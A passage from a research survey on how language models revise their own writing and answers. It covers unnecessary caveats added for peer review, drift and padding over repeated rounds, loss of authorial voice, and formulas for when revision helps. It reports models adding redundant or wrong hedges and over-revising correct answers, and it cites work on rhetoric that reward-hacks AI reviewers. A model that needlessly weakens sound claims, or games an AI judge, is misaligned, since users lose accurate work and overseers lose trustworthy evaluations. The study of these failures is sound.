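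The results are more mixed when all changes are counted, including softer ones. Both students found that GPT-6-astra had changed 48 claims, and they agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. Every change to a claim that both considered overstated or contradicted was warranted, while all four changes to claims that both considered supported were unnecessary. Most of the sample came from claims the tracker had marked as retracted, so it provides little evidence about ordinary softening, which was more than three times as common under this prompt.

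The check also shows that the retraction rates are uncertain. The tracker counted 46 retractions, but both students confirmed only 18 of them, and at least one student confirmed 28. If the tracker overcounted as much elsewhere, the 11 to 25% in the review chains would be too high, though the contrast with Claude would probably remain because it is so large. The researchers also had a model judge whether the original claims were overstated, using a summary of each paper's evidence. Two other students checked 12 claims that the model had labelled overstated or contradicted and agreed with none of the labels, so the researchers drew no conclusions from them.

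The added caveats are harder to defend than the retractions. The students examined 60 ungrounded qualifications, 36 by GPT-6-astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. A redundant caveat was true but gave a careful reader no new information, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

GPT-6-astra had to make these changes after seeing only one paragraph. In the ALTI case, the students thought it was right to reject the explanation, because the paper never separated input length from other differences between the datasets. But the paragraph alone couldn't show this, since it would have been the same if the paper had reported the missing comparison two pages later.

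In another paper, the authors claimed that the plain-language summaries in the journal eLife simplified research more than those in a different collection, and the paper's readability scores confirmed this. GPT-6-astra hadn't seen the scores, so it could only weaken the claim, writing that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". Someone with the whole paper could have answered a sceptical reviewer by citing the scores.

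In a second task, the models wrote new paragraphs from a sheet listing a paper's methods and results, including the unfavourable ones. This gave them more evidence than they had for revision. In paragraphs analyzing results, GPT-6-astra added 0.52 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, compared with 1.30 when it revised the authors' version. In discussion paragraphs, it added 0.98, compared with 1.32. The extra evidence may have lowered the rates, but the prompt also didn't mention peer review, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Even with the sheet, GPT-6-astra put at least one ungrounded qualification in every discussion paragraph.

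Human authors respond differently to real reviewers. Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019), in *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations*, used software to compare 446 reports of clinical trials before and after review. The average number of sentences about limitations rose from 2.48 to 3.87, while the use of words like "might" and "suggest" hardly changed. In the two papers they examined closely, reviewers had asked for some statements to be toned down and others to be made less speculative. Medicine has different conventions from computer science, and real authors know much more about their studies than a model given one paragraph. But a model that revises only to correct overclaiming addresses just one kind of reviewer complaint.

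### How AI reviewers and human readers judged the revisions

Liao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score two versions of each paragraph from 1 to 10, a polished version and one that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. The second version scored higher for all four models that had written revisions. The overall gain was 1.22 points for GPT-6-astra and 0.69 for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6-astra's soundness score rose by 1.84.

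Some of this gain is reasonable. The reviewers were told to check whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, so they should prefer a narrower claim when that evidence is thin. They complained less about overclaiming in the GPT versions' revisions. They complained more often that GPT-6-astra's revisions were too cautious, but the average score in reviews with that complaint was still higher than the average for its polished paragraphs.

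To isolate the effect of the caveats, the researchers had Grok 4.7 delete only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 revisions. The overall score fell by an average of 0.82 points and soundness by 1.12, and both fell under each reviewer and for every writer. Length may account for part of this, since the overall score fell by 0.41 when the deletion removed less than 15% of the words and by 1.24 when it removed more than 23%. Deleting the same number of other words would help show how much of the drop comes from length. But the score fell even when little text was removed, so the AI reviewers probably did reward the caveats themselves.

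Four PhD students reacted differently. Each read 20 paragraphs by GPT-6-astra, half polished and half revised to address a reviewer's concerns, without knowing where they came from. They rated author certainty from 1 to 5 and everything else from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Polished | Revised for a reviewer's concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Flow | 6.05 | 5.25 |
| Effort needed | 2.55 | 3.60 |
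| Ease of finding the main claim | 6.10 | 5.78 |
| Certainty of the authors | 4.35 | 3.38 |

The students found the revised paragraphs harder to read, while the AI reviewers gave the same kind of revision higher marks for clarity. The students answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so they understood the basic content of each, though the questions may have been too easy to show a difference. Four students are too few to represent readers in general. They also compared whole revisions, so the caveats may not be the only reason for their lower ratings. Neither the students nor the AI reviewers scored the original paragraphs, so it's unclear whether either version was an improvement.

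Abdulhai and colleagues report that 21% of the reviews at a recent leading AI conference were AI-generated. Liao and colleagues worry that AI writers and AI reviewers could reinforce each other's preference for caveats, but two larger experiments with whole papers found that AI reviewers prefer confident writing.

Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, made confident and cautious versions of 504 conference submissions while trying to keep the scientific content the same. All six AI reviewers favoured the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious one higher for 6%, with ties for the rest. Its score was high enough for acceptance only with the confident version for 21% of papers, and only with the cautious version for 2.8%. When the researchers added words like "may" and "likely" to the confident versions,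 scores fell for all three reviewers they tested.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in 120 submissions. Stating claims and novelty more cautiously lowered the overall score by an average of 0.35 points, and tying claims more closely to the tested settings lowered it by 0.29.

The type of caveat may explain part of the conflict, since a sentence about an untested alternative gives a reviewer more to consider than an extra "may". But this can't be the whole explanation, because the narrower claims in the second experiment closely resemble some of GPT-6-astra's changes. The amount of text probably matters too. A reviewer who has only one paragraph and is told to judge the claims by the evidence in it has good reason to prefer a narrow claim, while a reviewer with the whole paper can see the evidence for a broader one. If so,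 an author who accepts GPT-6-astra's caveats throughout a paper could lose marks from an AI reviewer and make the paper harder for people to read, though neither whole-paper experiment used GPT-6-astra's revisions.

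## Rewording, padding and drift over repeated rounds

A model can also respond to a vague request by rewording the text without changing its substance. One such edit usually does little harm, but people often ask for repeated improvements, and small changes can add up until the text is bloated, repetitive or about something else. In some experiments this happens within a few rounds, while in others the text soon barely changes.

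### Superficial and substantive edits

*Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) describes a common way to classify edits that goes back to Faigley and Witte (1981). Surface edits keep the meaning and include changes to grammar, spelling and formatting. Meaning-changing edits add information, correct a fact, supply a citation or cut redundant material.

The amount of text an edit changes is a poor guide to whether it changes the substance. Correcting "1987" to "1978" changes two characters and fixes a factual error, while the reworded paragraph about the library's opening hours changed every sentence and kept the same unsupported claim. A better test is what the edit gives a reader or user that they didn't have before. That could be a different claim or a new reason in an argument, different behavior in a program, or a different answer or a repaired step in mathematics.

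### Measuring how far a text moves

Nobody can read thousands of revisions this closely, so researchers use automatic measures. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, use edit distance, the number of characters a program must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the next. They divide it by the length of the longer version:

change = edit distance / length of the longer version.

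An edit distance of 0 means the two texts are identical. Edit distance doesn't measure meaning, so replacing every word with a synonym produces a high score.

Javaji and colleagues use embeddings instead. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and it can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. If V(t) is the embedding of the output in round t, the two measures are

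drift from the first draft = 1 - V(1)·V(t) / (|V(1)| |V(t)|)

change between rounds = 1 - V(t-1)·V(t) / (|V(t-1)| |V(t)|).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so both measures are 0 when the arrows point the same way. Suppose every revision turns the arrow by 20 degrees, so the change between rounds is only 0.06. If four revisions all turn it in the same direction, the drift is 0.83. If the turns alternate between one direction and the other, the arrow is back where it started after the fourth revision and the drift is 0. A user who compares each version only with the previous one could miss a large drift.

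Embeddings also miss some changes. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three models rewrite 300 personal stories. The style changed a great deal, but the rewrites still had a similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 with the originals, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. The similarity score may also barely fall when a rewrite gets one number wrong or changes "caused" to "may have caused".

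### Twelve rounds of "improve it"

Javaji and colleagues tested four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) over 12 rounds, with a first answer followed by 11 revisions. The models worked on 50 tasks in each of three areas (scientific ideas, Python programming and hard competition mathematics). The vague requests were "improve it", "make it better" and "refine it". Each area also had two targeted requests, such as making code faster or easier to read.

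In the main text, the paper's vague requests begin with a statement that the model's work "can be better", but in the appendix they begin with a statement that it "is good". Only the first version implies that something is wrong, and it isn't clear which one the models received.

For ideas, the researchers measured the percentage of two- and three-word phrases in each answer that hadn't appeared in any earlier round. The table shows this percentage for round 12.

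| Request | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve it | 80.0 | 72.2 | 48.7 | 4.8 |
| Make it better | 76.6 | 57.2 | 56.4 | 4.9 |
| Refine it | 64.5 | 49.5 | 37.0 | 4.0 |
| More novel and surprising | 84.3 | 81.2 | 61.8 | 8.4 |
| More practical and feasible | 82.7 | 74.6 | 58.0 | 5.5 |

"Refine it" produced the least new wording from every model, so even near-synonyms can lead to different revisions. Padding was clearest in Llama. When Llama was asked for more novelty, its final answers were more than 16 times as long as its first ones, and over 90% of their phrases were repeats.

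New phrases don't necessarily bring new or better ideas, though. In one series, Claude first proposed swarms of tiny sensors that would follow ocean currents and map them. It was then asked repeatedly to be more novel and surprising. By round 3 it was proposing organisms linked by quantum entanglement, and it ended by describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. The AI judge's score for originality rose from 6 to 9 out of 10, while feasibility fell from 5 to 1. Claude did what this targeted request asked, but nobody told it after the first round to keep the idea workable.

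In programming, the models with the best first answers did worse as they revised. Claude's first answers passed the tests on up to 90% of tasks, but pass rates often fell close to zero by round 4. By round 12, Claude's programs also had 24 times as many lines as its first ones when the feedback was "improve it", and 44 times as many when it was "make it better" or "refine it". The growth was smaller when the feedback asked for speed (14 times) or readability (10 times).

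Javaji and colleagues' figures only partly support their description of this as growth with almost no new content. After the three vague requests, 43 to 63% of the phrases in Claude's last programs were new. Claude seems to have kept adding new code that the task didn't need, whereas Llama mostly repeated itself.

In mathematics, by contrast, accuracy averaged over all the requests rose from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude and from 6.9% to 40.5% for Llama. Most of the newly solved problems came in rounds 8 to 12. The request "Elaborate on each step" worked best by far, with final scores of 76% for Claude, 82% for Llama and 74% for GPT-OSS-20B. Llama reached about 34% with "improve it", 44% with "make it better" and at most 16% with "refine it".

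These gains need more checking before anyone relies on them. It is hard to believe that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, could solve 82% of such difficult problems and beat Claude. A program ran the code against tests, but another model, Gemini, graded the mathematics. Gemini saw all 12 attempts together, along with the correct answer. It gave Llama's reasoning an average of only 3.72 out of 10 in the last round. It may have marked long answers correct because they mentioned the right result somewhere.

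The gains weren't always permanent either. Asked to find the smallest size at which a certain graph becomes connected, Claude reached the right answer, 14, in round 3 and kept it until round 6, then switched to 15 and defended that for the remaining six rounds. Changes between rounds were smaller in mathematics than in the other two areas, usually below 0.05, even though revising corrected the most answers in mathematics.

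### How much the missing task explains

From the second round on, the models received only their previous output and the request to improve it. This could explain much of the damage to the code. The first prompt described the problem and sometimes included the library and the surrounding code. Without these, a correct ten-line snippet can look unfinished. A model might reasonably wrap it in functions, add error handling and rename things, and the result could then fail tests written for the original problem.

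One published series fits this explanation. The task was to label only the even-numbered ticks on a set of charts. The first four versions passed, the fifth failed because the name "plot_solution" wasn't defined, and the sixth failed because of an unclosed string. The first error could come from losing track of how the code was meant to be used, or it could be an ordinary slip. Every version after the sixth passed, so losing track of the task didn't always break the code for good. The judge still gave the later versions 1 out of 10 for how well they suited such a simple job.

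The targeted requests are better evidence. Claude's pass rate also fell sharply when it was asked to make the code faster, which is a clear goal, so vagueness can't be the only cause.

The missing task also affects the figures on length. The first prompt for ideas set a limit of 100 to 200 words, but the model's input in later rounds didn't include it. Some of the padding would have exceeded that missing limit.

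Javaji and colleagues left the task out on purpose, to see whether the models could stay coherent without it. Measuring the effect of vague feedback alone would require repeating the experiment with the original task in every prompt. The collapse in code is probably a poor guide to ordinary chats, where the first message normally stays in the model's context. It is more relevant to automated systems that pass a draft from one step to the next without the original instructions.

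### Why a revision keeps the draft's mistakes

A model's draft still influences its revision when the model can see the task. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave models a problem either alone or with a wrong solution that they were told to check before writing their own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 21 problems from HMMT 2025, a school mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each problem.

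| Model | Problem alone | With one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 |

Across 11 models and eight sets of problems, a wrong draft typically cost 10 to 20 points. The strongest models lost much less.

To see what the models were taking from the draft, the researchers used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. In an invented example with 2, 3, 4 and 5, a wrong draft might be (2 + 3) × 4 + 5, which makes 25. A model that keeps the first step could try (2 + 3) × 5 - 4, which makes 21. A correct solution, 2 × (3 + 4 + 5), has a different structure. The researchers represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. The models' new solutions were closer to the wrong draft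 than solutions they wrote without seeing it.

When told that the draft was wrong, the models still scored much lower on most of the tests than they did without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse than with no draft even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong itself, although the Nemotron models largely recovered in that case. So a model can detect a fault and still build its next attempt around the same plan. The same may happen in prose, where a model that rewrites every sentence of a weak argument often keeps the points in the same order and leaves out the same step.

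The effect can build up over several rounds. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solutions, its accuracy gradually fell. When it solved each problem from scratch several times and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose. Cheng and colleagues also trained the model to start again whenever it judged a draft wrong. On problems from another competition, this raised its score when given a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, still short of the 51.9% it scored with no draft. The training also made it worse at using correct drafts.

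Cheng and colleagues deliberately gave models wrong drafts for hard problems, and they also found that correct drafts generally help. In ordinary use a model gets both kinds, so the benefit and harm could roughly cancel out. This would reconcile their results with those of Tao and colleagues, who found that revising multiple-choice answers was about as good as answering again from scratch.

### Longer feedback from small models

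A model's own feedback can also be padded. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026), eight small models answered math and logic questions. For each wrong answer, the model received its own reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote a hint that didn't give the answer away. It then tried the question again with the hint but without its earlier attempt.

Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points. Some of that gain could have come from a second try, since the models retried only the questions they had got wrong. The models weren't shown their old drafts, so those couldn't have misled them, and the hints themselves must have been of little use. Many hints were too general or illogical, and the longer ones often repeated fragments of reasoning or continued the question.

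Models that wrote longer hints tended to gain less. Harder questions might explain this by leading to longer hints, so the researchers compared 100 examples of similar difficulty by hand. The long hints were still mostly noisy and unsuccessful, while short, targeted ones led to correct answers. The models were tiny by current standards, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and they were answering questions rather than revising prose. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a long self-critique is a careful one. The same caution applies to the paragraphs that doubled or tripled in length when models reviewed their own work.

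### When repeated revision settles down

Repeated revision can settle on a stable text rather than collapse. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers for ten rounds. With randomness set to the minimum, the average change score fell from 0.059 in the first revision to 0.0003 in the last. Every abstract reached a point where the model returned it unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average.

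At the normal setting the model kept making tiny edits, but the pattern was similar. The average change in round t closely followed the curve

change ≈ 0.0585 × e^(-0.923t) + 0.0070.

One part of the model's editing shrinks by about 60% each round. The other is a minimum level of small edits, such as moving a hyphen, that the model never quite stops making.

GPT-5.5 also saw only the latest version (with the paper's title), so hiding earlier rounds from a model doesn't necessarily cause drift. But an abstract contains most of what the model needs to know, and every prompt told it to preserve all claims and numbers, keep any sentence that was already optimal and avoid needless paraphrase. GPT-5.5 is also much newer than the four models in the 12-round experiment. Nobody has tested how much of the stability comes from these rules and how much from the model.

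An AI judge preferred the final version of all ten abstracts it compared and found no change in meaning, but no human checked this. A model can also keep rewording text without making progress. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o kept replacing the vocabulary of its own instructions while their structure stayed the same.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that results stabilised when they repeated a much less detailed instruction, such as "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." Most of the work used Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Its answers to multiple-choice questions about social bias reached their best score after one round and stayed there. When it rewrote toxic text, toxicity fell over several rounds and levelled off within six on average.

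The researchers propose that the instruction activates a moral concept inside the model, which makes its answers less variable. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to recognize toxicity from the model's internal activity. Repeated moral instructions moved that activity towards the non-toxic side, where it stabilized. But when the researchers gave the model an immoral instruction at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the activity immediately swung back towards toxicity. The stability therefore depends on repeating the same instruction, and the earlier rounds don't seem to have made the model more resistant to immoral ones.

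This is a counter-example to the idea that general feedback always leads to drift, but the conditions were favourable. The instruction names the quality to aim for, which "improve it" doesn't, though it doesn't point to a fault. The model also saw the whole conversation each time, including the original question. Liu and colleagues left out reasoning tasks and accept earlier evidence that this kind of correction is superficial. A flat toxicity score also can't show whether the revisions preserved the rest of the text.

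A text can also settle into a worse version. In another of Tao and colleagues' tests, five models read film reviews and guessed each reviewer's score out of 10. When the models reconsidered their guesses, their squared error rose by between 5 and 29%, while the error of people who reconsidered their own guesses fell by 18%. Tao and colleagues think the models may have been moving towards the ratings they give by default, though they acknowledge that other explanations are possible. In line with their explanation, models usually improved people's guesses, which were less accurate than the models' own to begin with.

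### Losing the writer's voice

If a model's revisions move towards its own defaults, different people's writing should start to sound alike. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured this with programs that identify authors by their style. They trained the programs on each person's original writing, and then tested them on other messages before and after a model had rewritten them. They call the loss the Idiolect Erasure Rate (an idiolect is one person's way of using language):

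erasure rate = accuracy on the original messages - accuracy on the rewritten messages.

The table shows the results for the program most sensitive to style, after a small model rewrote the texts for clarity and professionalism. Accuracy is in per cent and the erasure rate in percentage points.

| Texts | Original | Rewritten | Erasure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs, 50 authors | 81.5 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
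| Work emails, 20 authors | 71.3 | 18.8 | 52.5 |
| News articles, 25 authors | 71.0 | 70.0 | 1.0 |

The journalists each covered their own subject, so the program could still recognize them by topic. Larger commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and a version of Gemini, erased nearly as much style from the blogs and emails. Correcting only grammar and spelling did far less damage. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice helped a little, but the text still lost most of the style that the program relied on.

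The study tested only one round of revision. It also measured whether a computer could recognize the author, and a friend might still know who wrote an email from its subject matter.

Van Nuenen asked three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, simply to improve each story while preserving its meaning. On average, contractions fell by 31% (one writer's "I'm absolutely broken" became "I am absolutely broken"), first-person pronouns fell by 9%, and commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Asking the models only to "rewrite" the story had almost the same effect, so the word "improve" wasn't responsible. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third.

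The rewritten stories used fewer words like "because" and "therefore" and more abstract nouns like "realization", and the narrators more often looked back on events from a distance. The models still used fewer causal words when asked to preserve the author's voice. Losing these words mostly changes the tone of a personal story, but in an argument a missing "because" can remove the link between a claim and its reason.

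## When a second pass gains more than it loses

Whether revision helps depends on both how good the first draft was and how well the model revises. A model that fixes a fifth of its mistakes and spoils a tenth of its good answers will improve a poor set of answers and damage an excellent one. For tasks with a right answer, a short formula gives the first-draft accuracy at which the gains and losses cancel out.

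### The break-even point

Suppose a model answers a set of questions and then revises all its answers. Three numbers determine the result:

- a is the share of first answers that are right.
- f is the chance that revising fixes a wrong answer.
- b is the chance that revising spoils a right answer.

The right answers at the end are the ones that stayed right plus the ones the model fixed:

accuracy after revision = a(1 - b) + (1 - a)f.

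Subtracting the original accuracy, a, gives the change:

(1 - a)f - ab.

Revision helps only if the first term (the gains) is larger than the second (the losses), which is true when

a < f / (f + b).

In the example above, f is 0.2 and b is 0.1, so the break-even point is 67%. If the model starts at 40%, its accuracy rises to 48%. If it starts at 90%, its accuracy falls to 83%.

The formula comes from a decomposition in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which calls 1 - b the confidence level and f the critique score. The paper's results on school maths show why starting accuracy matters. GPT-4 Turbo spoiled 3.2% of its right answers and fixed 23.9% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it started above its break-even point of about 88%. Llama3-8B spoiled 8.3% of its right answers and still rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, because it had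 many more wrong answers and fixed 44.9% of them.

The condition becomes very strict for accurate models. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that f must be more than 3 times b when a model starts at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times b when it starts at 95%. At 95%, a model that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it fixes every mistake. Reitich also reanalyzed a result from Huang and colleagues, in which one round of unguided revision cut GPT-4's score from 191 to 183 out of 200. GPT-4 had only 9 wrong answers to fix, so it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones.

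A strong model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's, and GPT-3.5 corrected far more of its errors. The evidence that this holds generally is mixed. In Yang and colleagues' school maths results, the larger Qwen and DeepSeek models fixed a smaller share of their mistakes than the smaller ones did, but the larger Llama model fixed slightly more.

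### Where revision helped in 2026

Stav and colleagues chose tasks on which they thought revision had a good chance of helping:

- 234 logic puzzles. In one example, the model has to make 19 variables true or false so that 40 conditions all hold. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only means going through the conditions.
- About 900 problems from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. About 500 have open answers and 400 are multiple choice.
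- 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge.
- Three word games: Wordle (200 games), Hangman (240) and Codenames (400).

On the puzzles and games, the model reviewed its first answer and gave a final one in a single step. On the other tests, it wrote a critique and then a new answer. It received no outside information. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after revision. "Gemini Pro" is Gemini 3 Pro Preview, except on Humanity's Last Exam, where it is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

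| Model | Logic puzzles | BIG-Bench, open | BIG-Bench, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
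| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

With all five models pooled, revision improved scores on every test, including the games, by a statistically significant amount. Individually, every model improved significantly on the logic puzzles and open questions, but only two of the five did so on each multiple-choice test.

Stav and colleagues report fixed and spoiled answers as shares of the whole test. We get f by dividing the fixed share by the share of answers that were wrong at first, and b by dividing the spoiled share by the share that were right at first. On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku started with 140 right answers and 260 wrong ones. It fixed 51 and spoiled 53, so f is 51/260, or 19.6%, and b is 53/140, or 37.9%. That puts the break-even point at 34.1%, just below Haiku's starting accuracy, which explains the small loss. The next table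 gives Haiku's rates on all four tests.

| Test | First accuracy | Fixed (f) | Spoiled (b) | Break-even | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75.6 | 74 | 0 | 100 | 93.6 |
| BIG-Bench, open | 28.8 | 14 | 24 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
| BIG-Bench, multiple choice | 35.0 | 20 | 38 | 34.1 | 34.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0 | 12 | 77 | 13.8 | 13.5 |

On the logic puzzles, Haiku fixed 42 of its 57 wrong answers and made none of its right answers wrong. When revision makes no right answers wrong, it can't lower accuracy, however good the first answers were.

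The last row shows that a higher score after revision doesn't necessarily make a model's revisions trustworthy. On the exam questions, Haiku changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones. Its score rose only because it started with 178 wrong answers and fixed 22 of them. Someone who already had a right answer would have been much better off not asking for a revision.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with finding mistakes, because a model that answered again without looking for errors would also change many of its answers. The models that Tao and colleagues tested gained almost nothing from revising multiple-choice maths answers, but they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the models can detect errors. But models are more likely to be both wrong and inconsistent on questions they find hard, so some of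 the difference would appear even without any checking. When the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, the models fixed 17% to 41% of them, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three remaining options.

### More rounds

If f and b stay the same from round to round, the break-even point is also where accuracy ends up. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the accuracy after t rounds:

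accuracy after t rounds = U - (1 - b - f)^t × (U - a), where U = f / (f + b).

A model moves towards U whether it starts above or below it. With Haiku's rates on the exam questions, U is 13.8%. One round takes Haiku from 11.0% to 13.5%, so further rounds would add at most about 0.3 points.

Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from one round and found that the formula closely predicted accuracy over five rounds, across eight models and eight sets of tasks. Accuracy converged to the same value even when they artificially changed its starting point. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and each round used only the latest answer. If a model can see all its earlier attempts, or if the easy mistakes are gone after the first round, f may well change.

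### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

To find out which tasks benefit most from revision, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the 23 types of BIG-Bench problem from 1 to 100 on two criteria: how easily someone could check an answer without outside information, and how much reasoning the task needed. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with reasoning, where 1 would mean that both put the tasks in the same order. The gain had almost no correlation (0.05) with the models' accuracy on their first answers.

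Accuracy rose most in zebra puzzles (16.2 points), where the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, and in puzzles about who is lying (13.4 points). It fell by 4.3 points in film recommendation and 3.4 in a task about sarcasm, both of which had low ratings for reasoning and checkability. But the ratings did not always match the results, as zebra puzzles were rated only 36 for checkability and accuracy fell by 2.1 points on a geometry task that needed a lot of reasoning.

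The prompts may explain part of this pattern. For the BIG-Bench problems, the first prompt asked for a short answer in a fixed format, while the revision prompt allowed step-by-step reasoning. If the models often skipped the reasoning the first time, the second pass would help most on tasks that need reasoning, even if the models never found a specific mistake. The comparison is fairer on Humanity's Last Exam because both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. The gains there were 1.2 to 7 points.

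The revision prompt for the logic puzzles was also far more specific than "make this better". Its instructions were to go through the conditions one by one and make sure that every variable had a value. The researchers kept new facts about the puzzle out of the prompt, but it described a complete method for finding a fault. The large gains therefore show what models can do when given exact instructions for checking their work.

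### Over-revision in Codenames

In this version of Codenames, the model gets three target words and three decoys. It has to give a one-word clue that leads a guesser to the targets. The guesser gains a point for each target and loses one for each decoy. There is often more than one good clue. The revision prompt told the model to keep a good clue and replace a risky or weak one.

Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Stav and colleagues describe this as a failure to keep clues that already worked. They mark statistical significance only for improvements, so it isn't clear whether the fall was due to chance.

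Frequent changes weren't always harmful. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85.0% of its clues and DeepSeek 77.2%, and both scored higher afterwards. Haiku changed only 2.1% of its guesses in Hangman. The problem was therefore specific to Haiku's revision of clues, though a model that changes nearly everything isn't using the option to leave good work alone.

### Why CorrectBench reports broad gains

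In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion than most research on unguided revision. They report that self-correction substantially improves accuracy on CorrectBench, their benchmark of common sense, maths and code, especially on complex reasoning. Several of their methods use web searches or other tools. The table shows the average change in percentage points for the four that don't.

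| Method | Common sense | Graduate science (GPQA) | School maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCI | -3.7 | +1.4 | +0.5 | -5.3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | -1.4 | +18.9 | +5.8 | +4.3 |
| Self-Refine | +1.1 | +22.1 | +5.3 | not tested |
| Reflexion without tools | -16.1 | +0.7 | -18.8 | not tested |

RCI is the closest to vague feedback, because it prompts the model to review its answer for problems and then improve the answer based on them. Its average effect across all seven question sets was about -0.3 points, which agrees with the negative results from Huang and colleagues and from RefineBench. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions that would test each fact in its answer, answers them separately, and then revises. Most of the disagreement disappears once we separate general requests to find problems, as in RCI, from structured ways of looking for them, as in Chain-of-Verification.

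Other experiments confirm that the prompt matters. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts on Llama3-8B. These are averages over three tests:

| Prompt | Fixed (f) | Spoiled (b) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages confidence in the answer | 14.6 | 3.8 | 79% |
| Asks the question again | 29.3 | 9.1 | 76% |
| Asks for a critique | 48.7 | 32.2 | 60% |

Asking for a critique fixed the most mistakes, but it also changed so many right answers to wrong ones that it helped only when the first answers were fairly poor. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found something similar after testing 11 models with five prompts on yes-or-no reading questions. All five prompts lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, and pressing the models to change their answers increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

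Zhang's main results, from 29 open models, vary a lot by task. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation.

Differences in baselines can also make revision look much better or worse than it is. Llama-3.1-8B answered 17.4% of school maths questions correctly on its first attempt in Zhang's experiment and 81.6% in CorrectBench. Both experiments drew on the same collection of problems, so the gap must come largely from the prompts, the output limits or the way the researchers extracted the answers. Revision raised the score in Zhang's experiment by 25.5 points, but only to 43.0%, far below the model's first attempt in CorrectBench. Much of that gain could have come from completing or reformatting answers that went wrong for technical reasons.

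CorrectBench has a similar problem with GPQA, where it reports its largest gains. The average first score was 18.6%, below the 25% that guessing would give in GPQA's usual four-option format. Self-Refine's first prompt also included nine worked examples, while the baseline prompt had none, so the 22-point difference doesn't measure revision alone.

Even if we accept the scores, the formula explains why gains would be so uneven. Tie and colleagues measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected wrong answers and how often it spoiled right ones when using Chain-of-Verification. The answers came from several models, so we have to assume the rates also apply to Claude's own answers.

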